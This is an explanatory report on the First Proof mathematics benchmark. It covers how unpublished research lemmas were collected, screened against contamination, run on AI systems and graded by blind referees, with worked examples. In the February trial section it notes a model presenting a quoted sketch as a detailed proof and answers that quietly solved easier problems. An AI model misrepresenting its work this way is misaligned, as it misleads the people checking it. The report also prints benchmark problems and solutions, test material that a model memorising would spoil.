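# How the second First Proof batch of mathematics problems was built and graded, June 2026

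## First Proof and its February 2026 trial round

First Proof is a series of tests, run by university mathematicians, of whether AI systems can prove statements from current mathematical research without human help. The organisers use statements that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so that a system cannot look up the answer. The first batch of ten problems came out in February 2026 as an informal trial in which anyone could take part and nobody officially graded the results. The second batch was a formal benchmark, with fixed tasks and rules so that readers could compare systems. Between March and June 2026 the organisers collected ten new problems, gave them to four AI systems and had 30 anonymous specialists grade the 39 resulting proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported that that spring's public models produced at least one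 passing proof for seven of the ten problems.

Most of the rules for the second batch address difficulties the organisers had with the first batch, in the February trial.

### What the project tests

Before mathematicians can prove a result, someone has to choose the question and often invent the definitions and theory in which it makes sense. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper that launched the first batch, gives the Poincaré conjecture as an example. Grigori Perelman's proof of this old conjecture about three-dimensional spaces depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on a kind of dynamics that Richard Hamilton had invented to describe how such objects change. The First Proof organisers give a system a finished, well-posed statement and ask only for a proof. A perfect score would not show whether the system can choose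 a question worth asking, and in June the organisers still had no concrete proposal for testing that.

The statements are lemmas, smaller results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. Problem 4 of the first batch, from Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, is an example. It concerns two polynomials p and q of the same degree, each with leading coefficient 1 and only real roots. A fixed formula combines their coefficients into a third polynomial, p ⊞ q. To compute Φ for a polynomial with roots λ₁, …, λₙ, one adds up 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) over all the other roots λⱼ for each root λᵢ, squares each total, and sums the squares. Φ grows without limit as two roots approach each other. The question is whether 1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q) always holds. Every term is defined and the answer is yes or no, so the difficulty is in the proof.

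A proof is an argument that leads from definitions and established results to the statement, leaving out only steps that a competent reader can fill in. How much a writer may leave out is a matter of judgement, and people disagreed about it in February. The need for judgement also makes proofs laborious to grade. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred research-level problems that OpenAI funded, avoids this by asking for a number or a formula, which a program can check. First Proof asks for the whole proof, so human experts have to read it.

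First Proof uses unpublished lemmas to avoid contamination, which occurs when a problem's answer is in a model's training text or in sources the model can look up. A model that correctly answers a published problem may only have retrieved the answer. Unpublished problems can still be exposed, because anyone who types one into a commercial model sends it to the company that runs the model. In their winter tests, the organisers switched off data sharing for training, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second batch, they required zero data retention, a setting under which the provider agrees not to store the queries it receives.

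A harness is a program that calls one or more AI models repeatedly, for example to draft a proof, check it and repair it. "One shot" means a single run per problem, with no human input after the organisers hand over the problem. A one-shot run can include many model calls by a harness.

### The people and the money

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin conceived First Proof, then invited Srivastava and Lauren Williams of Harvard to develop it with them, according to Moskowitz's article for Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. These four became the editors of the second batch. Seven more mathematicians, including Fields medalist Martin Hairer and applied mathematician Tamara Kolda, joined them in writing the first. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is when the dough ferments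 in one mass before the baker divides it into loaves.

The first batch had no budget. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing hosted a planning meeting in December 2025, and the authors declared that none of them worked for or advised an AI company during the project. The organisers had to pay for referees and computing for the second batch, so they set up a non-profit, the First Proof Foundation. Grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund. The organisers also asked for donations from the companies whose systems they might test. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and a gift from Google.org was still pending in June.

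The companies attach no conditions to these gifts, but the Foundation sets its own limits on their use. It spends the money on creating the problems and assessing the answers, including a modest research payment to each referee, and pays none of it to the editors or the directors. The organisers sought separate money from foundations to test non-commercial systems. OpenAI was still both a donor and, in June, an entrant, and gifts like its own helped pay the referees who graded its model. Blind grading protected against favouritism more than the accounting did, because the referees did not know which system had written which proof.

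### Ten lemmas and an open week

Over several weeks in the winter, the organisers tested about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, partly to find the limits of what the models could solve, and kept ten. A question qualified if the models had not found an earlier answer unknown to its author, if a model could restate the question in its own terms from a one-page statement, and if the author agreed to release a human proof on time. The proof could be no longer than about five pages, a limit that reflected the capacity of the public systems at the time. Ten of the eleven authors supplied one question each.

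The ten questions only partly represent the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are working on, though Abouzaid and colleagues describe them as a sample from it. By their own account, most of the questions are pieces of larger works whose main results were beyond current systems, and many would not merit publication alone. A lemma that fits on one page and has a five-page proof belongs to the part of research easiest to detach from the rest.

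On 5 February the organisers published the questions and posted the answers in encrypted form. Encryption kept the answers from participants and their models during the trial, and it committed the organisers to their own solutions in advance. They released the answers just before midnight, Pacific time, on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try any system in any way. The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts of their exchanges with the AI, and discussion took place on Zulip, an online message board. The round had no formal grading scheme, and the organisers wrote that ten questions without one should not count as a benchmark.

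They ran their own tests on 4 and 5 February, putting the questions to two public systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which prohibited web searches. Each question's author then commented on the best answer. The systems solved two problems. Joe Kileel found an answer to problem 9 essentially correct, and Kolda judged the best answer to problem 10 better than her own in one respect, because it needed less computation.

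Many of the other answers solved an easier problem than the one posed. Williams had asked for a Markov chain (a process that moves at random between states) whose long-run behaviour follows a given formula, and had ruled out chains that use the formula itself to set the moves. The models supplied the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that uses the formula in this way. Paul Nelson had asked for a single function that works in every case, but some answers built a different function for each case, which is much easier and already known. On Daniel Spielman's problem 6, ChatGPT said it could not answer and gave a partial result.

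The score of two out of ten is generous because it counts the best answer from two models and two prompts. It may also reflect contamination, since both problems that public models solved, 9 and 10, were closely related to published work. Problem 9 is a variant of a theorem that Kileel had published with two colleagues in 2024. The main idea in the answer to problem 10 had also been published, but the answer did not cite it. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda recalls that she suspected a known source only because the two systems' answers resembled each other, and that she had to find the paper herself. Related material did not guarantee a correct answer, though. A brief sketch of a proof for problem 1 had long been on Hairer's homepage, and ChatGPT merely quoted it as if it were a detailed proof.

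### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind sent in

Abouzaid told Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that the companies took the trial more seriously than the organisers had expected. OpenAI ran an unreleased internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts at midnight on 14 February, as the answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at first thought six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. The company had withdrawn its answer to problem 2 after reading the official commentary and the public discussion, and it described several others as still under review.

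The same page lists the human help the model received. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts by their own judgement. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". The model was also still in training. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, said it solved problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more as training went on, so no single version is known to have produced all five answers.

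Google DeepMind's entry followed a much stricter procedure. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, used Aletheia, an agent that runs on Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one component that generates a candidate proof and another that tries to verify it. They pasted in the problem statements unchanged. A fixed prompt then instructed Gemini to review each output as a journal reviewer would, mark the proof correct, wrong or fixable, and rewrite it if it was fixable. No one intervened before the final text was complete. Feng and colleagues ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different underlying models. Both produced answers to the same six problems and returned nothing on the other four. The designers had built in the option to abstain because expert time for checking proofs is scarce.

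The team could not publish before the deadline because of internal permissions, so they emailed their answers to the organisers 52 minutes before it. Abouzaid later confirmed that the answers had existed in time. According to the majority opinion of the mathematicians the team consulted, each of the six problems was solved correctly by at least one of the two versions.

| Problem and field | Organisers' runs of public models | OpenAI's internal model | Aletheia, better of two |
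|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stochastic analysis | Failed | Not among the five claimed | No answer |
| 2, representation theory | Failed | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct |
| 3, algebraic combinatorics | Failed | Not among the five claimed | No answer |
| 4, real-rooted polynomials | Failed | Probably correct | No answer |
| 5, algebraic topology | Right statement, sketchy proof | Probably correct | Correct |
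| 6, spectral graph theory | Failed | Probably correct | No answer |
| 7, lattices in Lie groups | Failed | Not among the five claimed | Correct |
| 8, symplectic geometry | Repairable gap | Not among the five claimed | Correct, by 5 experts to 2 |
| 9, tensor analysis | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |
| 10, numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct | Correct |

Together, the two companies' claims cover eight of the ten problems, all except 1 and 3. Moskowitz gives a more cautious total of at least six. There is no official figure because nobody was responsible for producing one.

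### Autonomy, correctness and cost

The organisers' published guidance was that a system should produce its proof autonomously, with no human contributing a mathematical idea or helping it isolate the core of the problem. It is doubtful that OpenAI's entry met that standard, because a person decided which strategies looked promising and suggested that the model retry them, though the strategies may have come from the model's own earlier attempts. The host of the newsletter that carried Kolda's essay called this "strictly against the rules of the project". But eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reported that OpenAI had not given the model proof strategies, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own description.

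It is less clear what would count as breaking the rules in this trial, because the organisers enforced none. The guidance does not settle a case raised by Feng and colleagues, in which a reviewer asks for clarification of a technical point, as journal referees often do, and the AI then tightens the argument. Feng and colleagues think such an exchange might still count as autonomous if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the human added no mathematics. But they acknowledge that at this level only an expert knows which point to ask about. OpenAI had made requests of this kind. Its researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, and when they later devised an automatic substitute for the human prompting, they tried it on only one of the proofs. Outsiders therefore could not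 check how much the help had mattered. Williams raised the problem with Howlett, asking: "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

Even Aletheia's score of six, which combines two runs, depended partly on human choice. The team acknowledged using their own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem. By their final assessment, version A alone solved four problems and version B alone solved five, one of them disputed. A mathematician working alone with such a system would need enough expertise to tell the good answer from the bad one.

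Correctness was just as hard to establish, as problem 8 shows. Abouzaid had asked about a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat pieces, with exactly four meeting at every corner. Each piece is Lagrangian, a condition from the geometry of classical mechanics, and the question was whether the surface can always be smoothed while preserving that condition. Version B's proof took the natural approach of smoothing the surface near each corner, then along each edge, and joining the results. Three outside specialists approved the proof before the deadline, but a mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team sought more opinions until it had seven. Three specialists and two mathematicians from neighbouring areas accepted the proof. One specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring area thought it incomplete because the joining step lacked detail. The organisers had found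 gaps at the same step in the public models' answers.

None of the seven experts said the argument contained an error. Feng and colleagues had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and they concluded that the experts agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about what that phrase allows. The comments they quote seem to support this conclusion, which also means that more experts would not have settled the matter. The experts needed a sharper definition of a minor revision, which the editors had to supply in June.

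Version A made a definite error on problem 7. The problem is to determine whether a certain kind of infinite group containing an element of order two can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold whose universal cover M is "rationally acyclic", which roughly means that M looks like a single point when its holes are measured with rational numbers. Version A used the Euler characteristic χ, which for a polyhedron is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. An element of order two gives a symmetry of M that moves every point, and dividing M by this symmetry gives a space M′ that M covers exactly twice. For finite shapes, χ(M) = 2χ(M′), so χ(M) is even. But a rationally acyclic space has χ = 1, and this contradiction would show that no such manifold exists. However, the doubling rule can fail for infinite spaces. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, gives an example in which a space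 and its quotient both have χ = 1. Version B found a valid proof using a different argument.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later study of automated proof checking, describes the slip as highly concealed and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty writing a precise disproof because explicit counterexamples are scarce on the web. The researchers cut version A's text down to its first argument and stated a convention that specialists take for granted, so that the checker would not focus on the wrong fault.

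Several verdicts changed within days. Before the deadline, all three experts had passed version A's answer to problem 8 after a quick look, but the team marked it inadequate on closer reading. The team had also guessed that version B's proof of problem 7 was wrong, and it turned out to be right. Because of a miscommunication, they had listed a correct answer to problem 10 as incorrect. OpenAI also reversed its position on problem 2. Everyone involved had every reason to be careful, so these changes suggest that any count of solved problems from the first week deserves little weight.

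The trial yielded almost no information about cost. OpenAI gave no figure, and Feng and colleagues published only the computation for each answer as a multiple of what an earlier version of their agent, Aletheia, had used on Erdős problem 1051. Every First Proof answer took more computation than that, and problem 7 took about ten times as much as anything the team had previously observed. These ratios are approximate because the underlying models differed, and they cannot be converted into dollars.

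### From trial to benchmark

The organisers announced the second batch on 14 March. In First Proof's *Second Batch Announcement* (2026) they promised one attempt per question, blind refereeing on a four-step scale and publication of the referee reports, and they kept to that in June. The editors had planned to test leading AI systems themselves and possibly add outside entries. By 28 May the list consisted of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams, with no system of Google's or Anthropic's own. The organisers had also planned a separate, ungraded public round for June, with solutions released after a few days. Under the June timetable, that round would start on the 17th, with the first solutions a week later and more problems to follow into July.

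The largest change was that the second batch excluded the companies' internal models, which in February had done far better than anything the public could use. According to Moskowitz, the organisers turned down offers to test such models. Williams's reason was that a public service for mathematicians has to test what they can get. The second batch therefore could not be used to measure how far ahead the unreleased systems were, but the organisers could run every test themselves, keep the logs and publish the bills.

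| | February 2026 | June 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem source | The organisers' own research | Invited mathematicians | Wider spread of fields and places |
| Page limit for the human proof | 5 | 8 | The old limit reflected the weaker models of the winter |
| Preliminary tests | OpenAI and Google models; providers kept queries for days or weeks | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models under zero data retention | To keep the problems out of company records |
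| Who may enter | Anyone, with any system | Public models, or harnesses that call only public models and whose code the organisers may publish | Results should describe tools that readers can use |
| Who runs the tests | Participants | First Proof | Outsiders could not see the prompts or the human help |
| Autonomy | Not verified | Near-guaranteed, in the organisers' words | Nobody could separate the human share from the AI's |
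| Grading | Informal discussion on Zulip | Two or three blind referees per proof, then one verdict from the editors | Quick opinions had proved unreliable |

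## How ten solved but unpublished problems were collected, March to May 2026

For the second batch, the organisers asked mathematicians in many fields for results they had proved but never put on the internet or in any public forum. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted problems that require a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages. In its 14 March announcement, First Proof also invited any mathematician with a suitable problem to write in.

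The batch again consisted of lemmas and small propositions. Six of the ten problems chosen came from longer papers that their contributors were still preparing. The organisers have since raised the limit to 12 pages, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

### The April meeting

In April, the contributors prepared their problems at a meeting hosted by the Simons Institute. One contributor, the mathematician Anna Gilbert, recalls about 20 candidate problems in *First Proof, Second Proof*. The participants came from different subfields so that the problems would cover a range of mathematics, and they spent part of the meeting asking AI models their questions.

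They also discussed whether they should do this unpaid. Mathematicians tend to see problems as belonging to the community, and they contribute them without pay, apart from travel and perhaps food. Gilbert says a business would certainly pay for such material and calls the data "incredibly valuable". She also compares AI companies' involvement in mathematics to drug companies sponsoring faculty or designing research trials, a conflict of interest the group was trying hard to avoid.

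One junior participant gave the models several recent papers from his field and asked for research questions that followed from them, a skill the benchmark does not test. To everyone's surprise, one of the questions was good enough that answering it would make a paper, but this was a single informal trial.

### What contributors had to agree to

Contributors had to supply a complete proof with accurate references to the literature. They could not discuss their problem with any AI system before the organisers announced the problems, except under zero data retention. They also had to commit to not working or consulting for an AI company from March to September 2026, a period that extended through the summer after the results came out on 10 June.

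The organisers had to trust contributors to follow the rule about AI systems. If a mathematician had asked a chatbot about a lemma months earlier, the organisers could learn of it only from that mathematician. The employment rule covered only AI companies. Two contributors worked at ETH Zurich and one at UCLA, and both universities had teams in the June tests. The listed conditions did not address this overlap, though it is not evidence that anyone passed on a problem.

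Finally, each contributor wrote a pre-registered statement for a general audience of mathematicians, explaining what was new in the argument, how the proof worked and how difficult the problem was, for example how long it had taken to solve. Because the organisers collected these statements before the June tests, contributors could not base their account of a problem's difficulty on whether machines had solved it.

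Some contributors also made predictions. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set problem 8, broke their proof into three steps: seeing that the answer is yes, constructing the required map, and giving a clear and correct verification. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of completing the first two steps and a 40–50% chance of completing the third. Richard Schwartz, who set problem 2, wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

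### Testing the candidates on AI models

Between 23 and 30 April, the contributors put their candidate problems to AI models through OpenRouter, a single interface to many companies' models. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5 at the "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, all under zero data retention. Each query had a 30-minute limit. The organisers wanted to be highly confident that a model could understand the problem, that no standard approach would solve it, and that no similar published proof would supply the answer.

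To check the first point, the contributors had to rephrase and adjust their questions to get the most out of the models, according to Gilbert. They also looked at whether a model's reasoning was roughly on the right track. Rephrasing made the test fairer, since a model that fails because it misread the question has not been tested on the mathematics. It could also reveal that a problem was too easy. One contributor found that the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably.

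The organisers dropped two problems at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature. For the other, a search with a language model found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the benchmark.

The tests were weakest on the third point, whether a nearby proof existed. According to Gilbert, the models did not search the web when they ran under zero data retention, and they sometimes invented references. The participants thought proofs were more likely to be correct without web access. But testing a model that cannot search gives little assurance that a search would find nothing, and the systems in the June tests could retrieve papers. A search eliminated one of the candidates, which shows how easily a contributor could overlook a relevant source.

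The contributors did not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention. OpenAI would have stored problems that the organisers were about to use to test OpenAI's own system. Three of the four systems in the June tests relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The April tests could therefore remove problems that the other models solved within half an hour but leave in problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could already solve.

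This also made the benchmark more informative. If the organisers had discarded every problem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could solve, its June score would have been close to zero whatever its ability. Any screening still makes the surviving problems somewhat harder for AI than those mathematicians first proposed, so a score of seven out of ten on such a set does not estimate how often AI could prove a typical lemma. The April tests alone probably had only a modest effect, since they removed just two of about 20 candidates.

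### Checking the human proofs and choosing ten

Each contributor suggested one human expert, who refereed the proof for clarity and correctness. Some contributors revised their proofs in response to the referee's report. According to Gilbert's description of the plan, the referees were also to check style and to work without language models.

This check was lighter than the one the AI proofs received in June, and a referee suggested by the author may be more inclined to trust the author. It still gave some protection against the worst mistake, setting a problem whose official answer was wrong.

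The organisers then chose ten problems for the benchmark and a smaller set for the public round. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the aim was a balance of mathematical fields, of geographic locations, and of difficulty and novelty as the authors perceived them.

Gilbert's account suggests that expectations about AI progress also influenced the selection. Her problem combined probability with graph theory, and in April the models struggled with one important point in the discrete part of the proof. Before the June tests, OpenAI announced a series of results in combinatorics, including solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős and disproofs of well-known conjectures. Gilbert took these results as a sign that a model would soon get past the difficult point in her proof too, and the problem went to the public set. If the organisers kept other problems out of the benchmark for the same reason,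 it was slightly harder for AI than a balanced selection from the 20 would have been.

The organisers came closer to balancing the problems by field than by where contributors worked. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a great breadth of subjects, and the final list runs from mathematical logic to operator algebras. But the list leans towards discrete mathematics and contains no problem labelled as number theory. Of the 17 named contributors, 11 worked in the United States, one in Canada and five in Europe. Only problem 3 had no contributor based in the United States. The organisers acknowledge that they recruited mostly in the United States, for logistical reasons.

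### The ten problems

The table gives each problem in simplified form, with the estimate of effort from its pre-registered statement.

| Problem and field | Contributors | What it asks | Estimate of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Dariusz Kalociński, Theodore Slaman | Is there a structure whose symmetries are all computable, although no one finite set of its elements is enough to define them all by simple formulas? | Several days |
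| 2, discrete geometry | Richard Schwartz | Prove that √3 is the lower limit on the length-to-width ratio of Möbius bands made from triangles in a certain way | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows his earlier proof; possibly years otherwise |
| 3, discrete probability | Aleksa Milojević, Benny Sudakov | For which p does a weighted sum of coin flips, each equal to 1 with probability p, reach its average with probability at least p? | No time given; a "nice note", not a breakthrough |
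| 4, metric geometry | Larry Guth | If a map wraps a thin four-dimensional box once over a thicker one without enlarging any surface's area, prove that one of two bounds on the side lengths holds | About two weeks, at a third of his working time |
| 5, stochastic partial differential equations | Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly, Lorenzo Zambotti | Does a heat equation with random noise and a sharp push at zero have at most one long-run equilibrium? | Four to five weeks |
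| 6, lattice theory | Joshua Greene, Duncan McCoy | In a lattice defined by a weighted tree with one exceptional vertex, prove that some vertex cannot be split into two parts in a specified way | Four to five months |
| 7, combinatorial topology | Sucharit Sarkar | Is a shape that records the ways of cancelling a word always contractible? | About an hour for a first result, then two to three hours before the search for a counterexample |
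| 8, matroids and tropical geometry | Sam Payne, Jidong Wang | Does an order-reversing symmetry of a matroid (an abstract model of linear independence) extend to a larger family of spaces? | No time given; within reach of an advanced graduate student |
| 9, algebraic combinatorics | Sylvie Corteel, John Lentfer | Find what certain coefficients of the coinvariant algebra count | No time given; the proof is "not too long" once one knows a trick |
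| 10, von Neumann algebras | Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli | Prove that operator algebras assembled along an irreducible graph have a property called proper proximality | Two to three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student |

These estimates cannot be compared directly, because Guth counted the time he had spent, while Elayavalli and his co-author predicted how long a student would need. The time also depends heavily on what the solver already knows. Slaman and Kalociński needed several days to find their example for problem 1, but one of the June referees thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could solve it in a few hours.

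Difficulty for people is also an unreliable guide to difficulty for AI. Gilbert mentions a professor who described his problem as homework that needs two hints, yet none of the models could solve it. The organisers balanced the set by perceived difficulty because they had no better measure, and the June results do not show how many days or months of human work a system can replace.

Problem 3 also fits the description "solved but unpublished" only loosely. Suppose several weights add up to 1, and each is included in a total with probability p, independently of the others. The total is then p on average. The problem is to find every p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. With a single weight of 1, this probability is exactly p, so no better bound is possible.

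Three equal weights show that the inequality fails for p between 1/3 and 1/2. The total reaches p only if at least two of the three weights count, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.4 this is 0.352, which is too small. A similar example with two equal weights rules out every p between 1/2 and 1.

The problem is much harder for p below 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov (2026) connected the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture of 1988 in *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean*, the paper on which the problem was based. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the ways to choose k of those numbers also give a nonnegative sum. In the probability problem, p corresponds to k/n, so proving the full conjecture would settle every p up to 1/4.

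When the contributors submitted the problem, mathematicians had proved the conjecture only in special cases and for n at least 10⁴⁶ times k, so the contributors could prove their inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Earlier work had covered p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but most of the range below 1/3 remained open. The problem still asked for all values of p, so the editors had no complete answer to compare with the AI proofs. The contributors had warned in their statement that the whole range up to 1/3 might be about as hard as the conjecture. In November, Fan and Chen (2026) proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture*, which settles the inequality for p up to 1/4.

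### Problem 7, step by step

Sarkar's problem came from a paper he was writing with Robert Lipshitz and Lenhard Ng. Each word of a certain kind has a shape defined for it, and the problem is to determine whether that shape is always contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A solid disc is contractible, but a circle and the surface of a ball are not.

The words are made of letters such as a and b and their inverses, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. A letter cancels with its inverse when the two stand side by side, and the problem considers only words that cancel completely. It also excludes words that contain a letter, its inverse and the same letter again in immediate succession, such as a a⁻¹ a. The following word satisfies both conditions:

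a a⁻¹ b b⁻¹ a a⁻¹

If the six letters are written along a horizontal line, there are two ways to join each one to an inverse with arcs above the line that do not cross. Both join b to b⁻¹. One also joins the first letter of the word to the second and the fifth to the sixth, while the other joins the first to the sixth and the second to the fifth. Each of these two drawings is a corner of the shape.

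An arc from the first letter to the fifth and another from the second to the sixth can be drawn so that they cross once. If we cut both arcs at the crossing, we can reconnect the loose ends without a crossing in two ways, which produce exactly the two drawings above. The drawing with one crossing therefore represents an edge between the two corners. For this word, the whole shape is a line segment, which is contractible.

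One can reconnect each crossing in two ways, so a drawing with two crossings gives a square, a drawing with three gives a cube, and so on. The problem allows only drawings that meet a condition on the regions between the arcs, which guarantees that every way of reconnecting the crossings joins letters to their inverses. The condition also forbids arcs from enclosing a region that does not touch the line.

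A slightly longer word gives a different kind of shape:

a a⁻¹ b b⁻¹ a a⁻¹ c c⁻¹ a a⁻¹

The letters b and c can only be joined to their own inverses, so they can be ignored. Number the remaining six letters from 1 to 6. There are five ways to join them without crossings, and so five corners:

| Corner | Letters joined |
|---|---|
| North | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 |
| South | 1–6, 2–3, 4–5 |
| X | 1–2, 3–6, 4–5 |
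| Y | 1–4, 2–3, 5–6 |
| Z | 1–6, 2–5, 3–4 |

An edge connects two corners when they share one arc and differ in the other two. North shares an arc with each of X, Y and Z, and so does South. No other two corners share an arc, so there are six edges. They form three paths from North to South, one through each of X, Y and Z, like lines of longitude on a globe.

Three drawings have two crossings. One joins 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 5. Reconnecting its two crossings in every possible way gives North, South, X and Z, so its square fills the space between the paths through X and Z. The other two squares fill the remaining spaces in the same way. The only other candidate is the drawing that joins 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6, in which all three arcs cross one another. These arcs enclose a triangle that does not touch the line, so the drawing is not allowed and no cube fills the inside of the globe.

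The shape is therefore a hollow sphere. Its Euler characteristic is 5 − 6 + 3 = 2, as it should be for a sphere. A hollow sphere is not contractible, so the answer to problem 7 is no.

In his statement, Sarkar describes how he and his co-authors reached the same answer. They took about an hour to prove that the shape is always connected and that every loop in it can shrink to a point, both of which are also true of a sphere. They then spent two to three hours trying to prove that every sphere in the shape can also shrink to a point, which is false in the example. When they gave up and looked for a counterexample, they found one immediately, "much to their disappointment".

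Sarkar thought the challenge was to understand a definition that seemed completely new, after which the properties were fairly easy to deduce. All four systems found counterexamples in June. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, proved that the shape in its example was a sphere, an approach that one referee thought most topologists would choose. Princeton's harness, Momus, also solved the problem, using a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed in April. The model could therefore do more when a harness called it repeatedly than the short April runs had shown.

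## What keeping the problems unpublished did and did not rule out

The organisers kept the problems unpublished so that a system that correctly proved a lemma could not simply have recalled the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to separate skill at solving problems from skill at searching the literature.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The contributor's proof has never been on the internet or in any public forum.
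2. Nobody else has published a proof of the same statement.
3. A proof that is nowhere public is not in a model's training text, and a system cannot find it on the web.
4. So a system that produces a correct proof did not copy the whole of it.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. Contributors could confirm that they had kept their own work private, but they could only report what they knew about anyone else. The conclusion is also narrow, because it does not establish how much of the proof came from published work on a related problem. The organisers of the first batch claimed only that secrecy "eliminates a substantial data contamination problem", not that it eliminates all contamination.

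### How an answer could still leak

The rules are from the second batch. Most of the last column is inference, because the organisers did not discuss these gaps individually.

| Route | Rule or check | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor's queries to AI models | No queries except under zero data retention | Queries that a contributor forgot or did not mention |
| A contributor's talks and drafts | The proof must not have appeared on the internet or in a public forum | Private seminars and drafts in colleagues' hands |
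| A web search during the test run | None, since the systems had internet access | Nothing, as long as the proof itself stayed offline |
| Somebody else's proof of the same statement | The April tests and the contributor's own knowledge | Papers that neither the contributor nor the models knew |
| A published proof of a similar statement | The same April tests | A good deal, as Problems 1 and 2 show |

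The February arrangements for queries were looser than the retention periods of three and 30 days suggest. The organisers interpreted the terms as allowing OpenAI to keep a chat longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google to keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers had read it. Zero data retention removes both exceptions.

The timing of the model releases was a second safeguard. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 research-level questions, gives 17 March as the release date of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23 April as that of GPT-5.5. Its contributors ran their queries from 23 to 30 April. A company trains a model before releasing it, so those queries could not have affected the models that First Proof tested a month later, unless a company updated one without changing its name.

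Talks and drafts are harder to assess. For the first batch, the organisers said explicitly that the answers had never appeared in talks. The wording for the second batch mentions only the internet and public forums, which presumably covers public lectures. Six problems came from papers in preparation and a seventh from an unpublished paper that Larry Guth worked on as a postdoc, so co-authors, and perhaps others, had seen drafts. A draft sent to a colleague could reach a training set if the colleague pasted it into a chatbot, and the listed conditions applied only to the contributors.

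The organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, allowed the programs to call models over the internet and fetch papers during the run. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports that in System A, the model that wrote the proofs and the model that criticised them could both search the web, and that a separate component for computations also searched the literature. Web access could not turn up a proof that was not online, but it made related literature easier to find. The organisers' only check against this was the April tests, in which, according to Gilbert, the models made no web searches.

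### Problem 2 and the paper Möbius band

Richard Schwartz's problem shows how much a related result can help. The related result concerns the band made by giving a strip of paper, one unit wide and β units long, a half twist and joining its ends. The ends join easily if the strip is long, but not if it is too short. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that β must exceed √3, about 1.73, if the band is to be smooth and not pass through itself. Mathematicians already knew how to make bands with β as close to √3 as they liked. Schwartz proved the conjecture in a paper that the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025.

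Paper bends but does not stretch, so the theorem concerns maps that preserve lengths within the surface. For First Proof, Schwartz instead cut the strip into triangles with their corners on its two long edges and let each triangle change shape when mapped into space. The side along the edge of the strip must get shorter, and the other two sides must get longer. He called this a squeeze map and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit. He described the band only as an infinite strip with a shift-and-flip symmetry and never used the word Möbius.

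The published theorem does not cover squeeze maps, so a system could not solve the problem just by citing it. Schwartz wrote in his pre-registered statement that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the argument and adapt it to squeeze maps.

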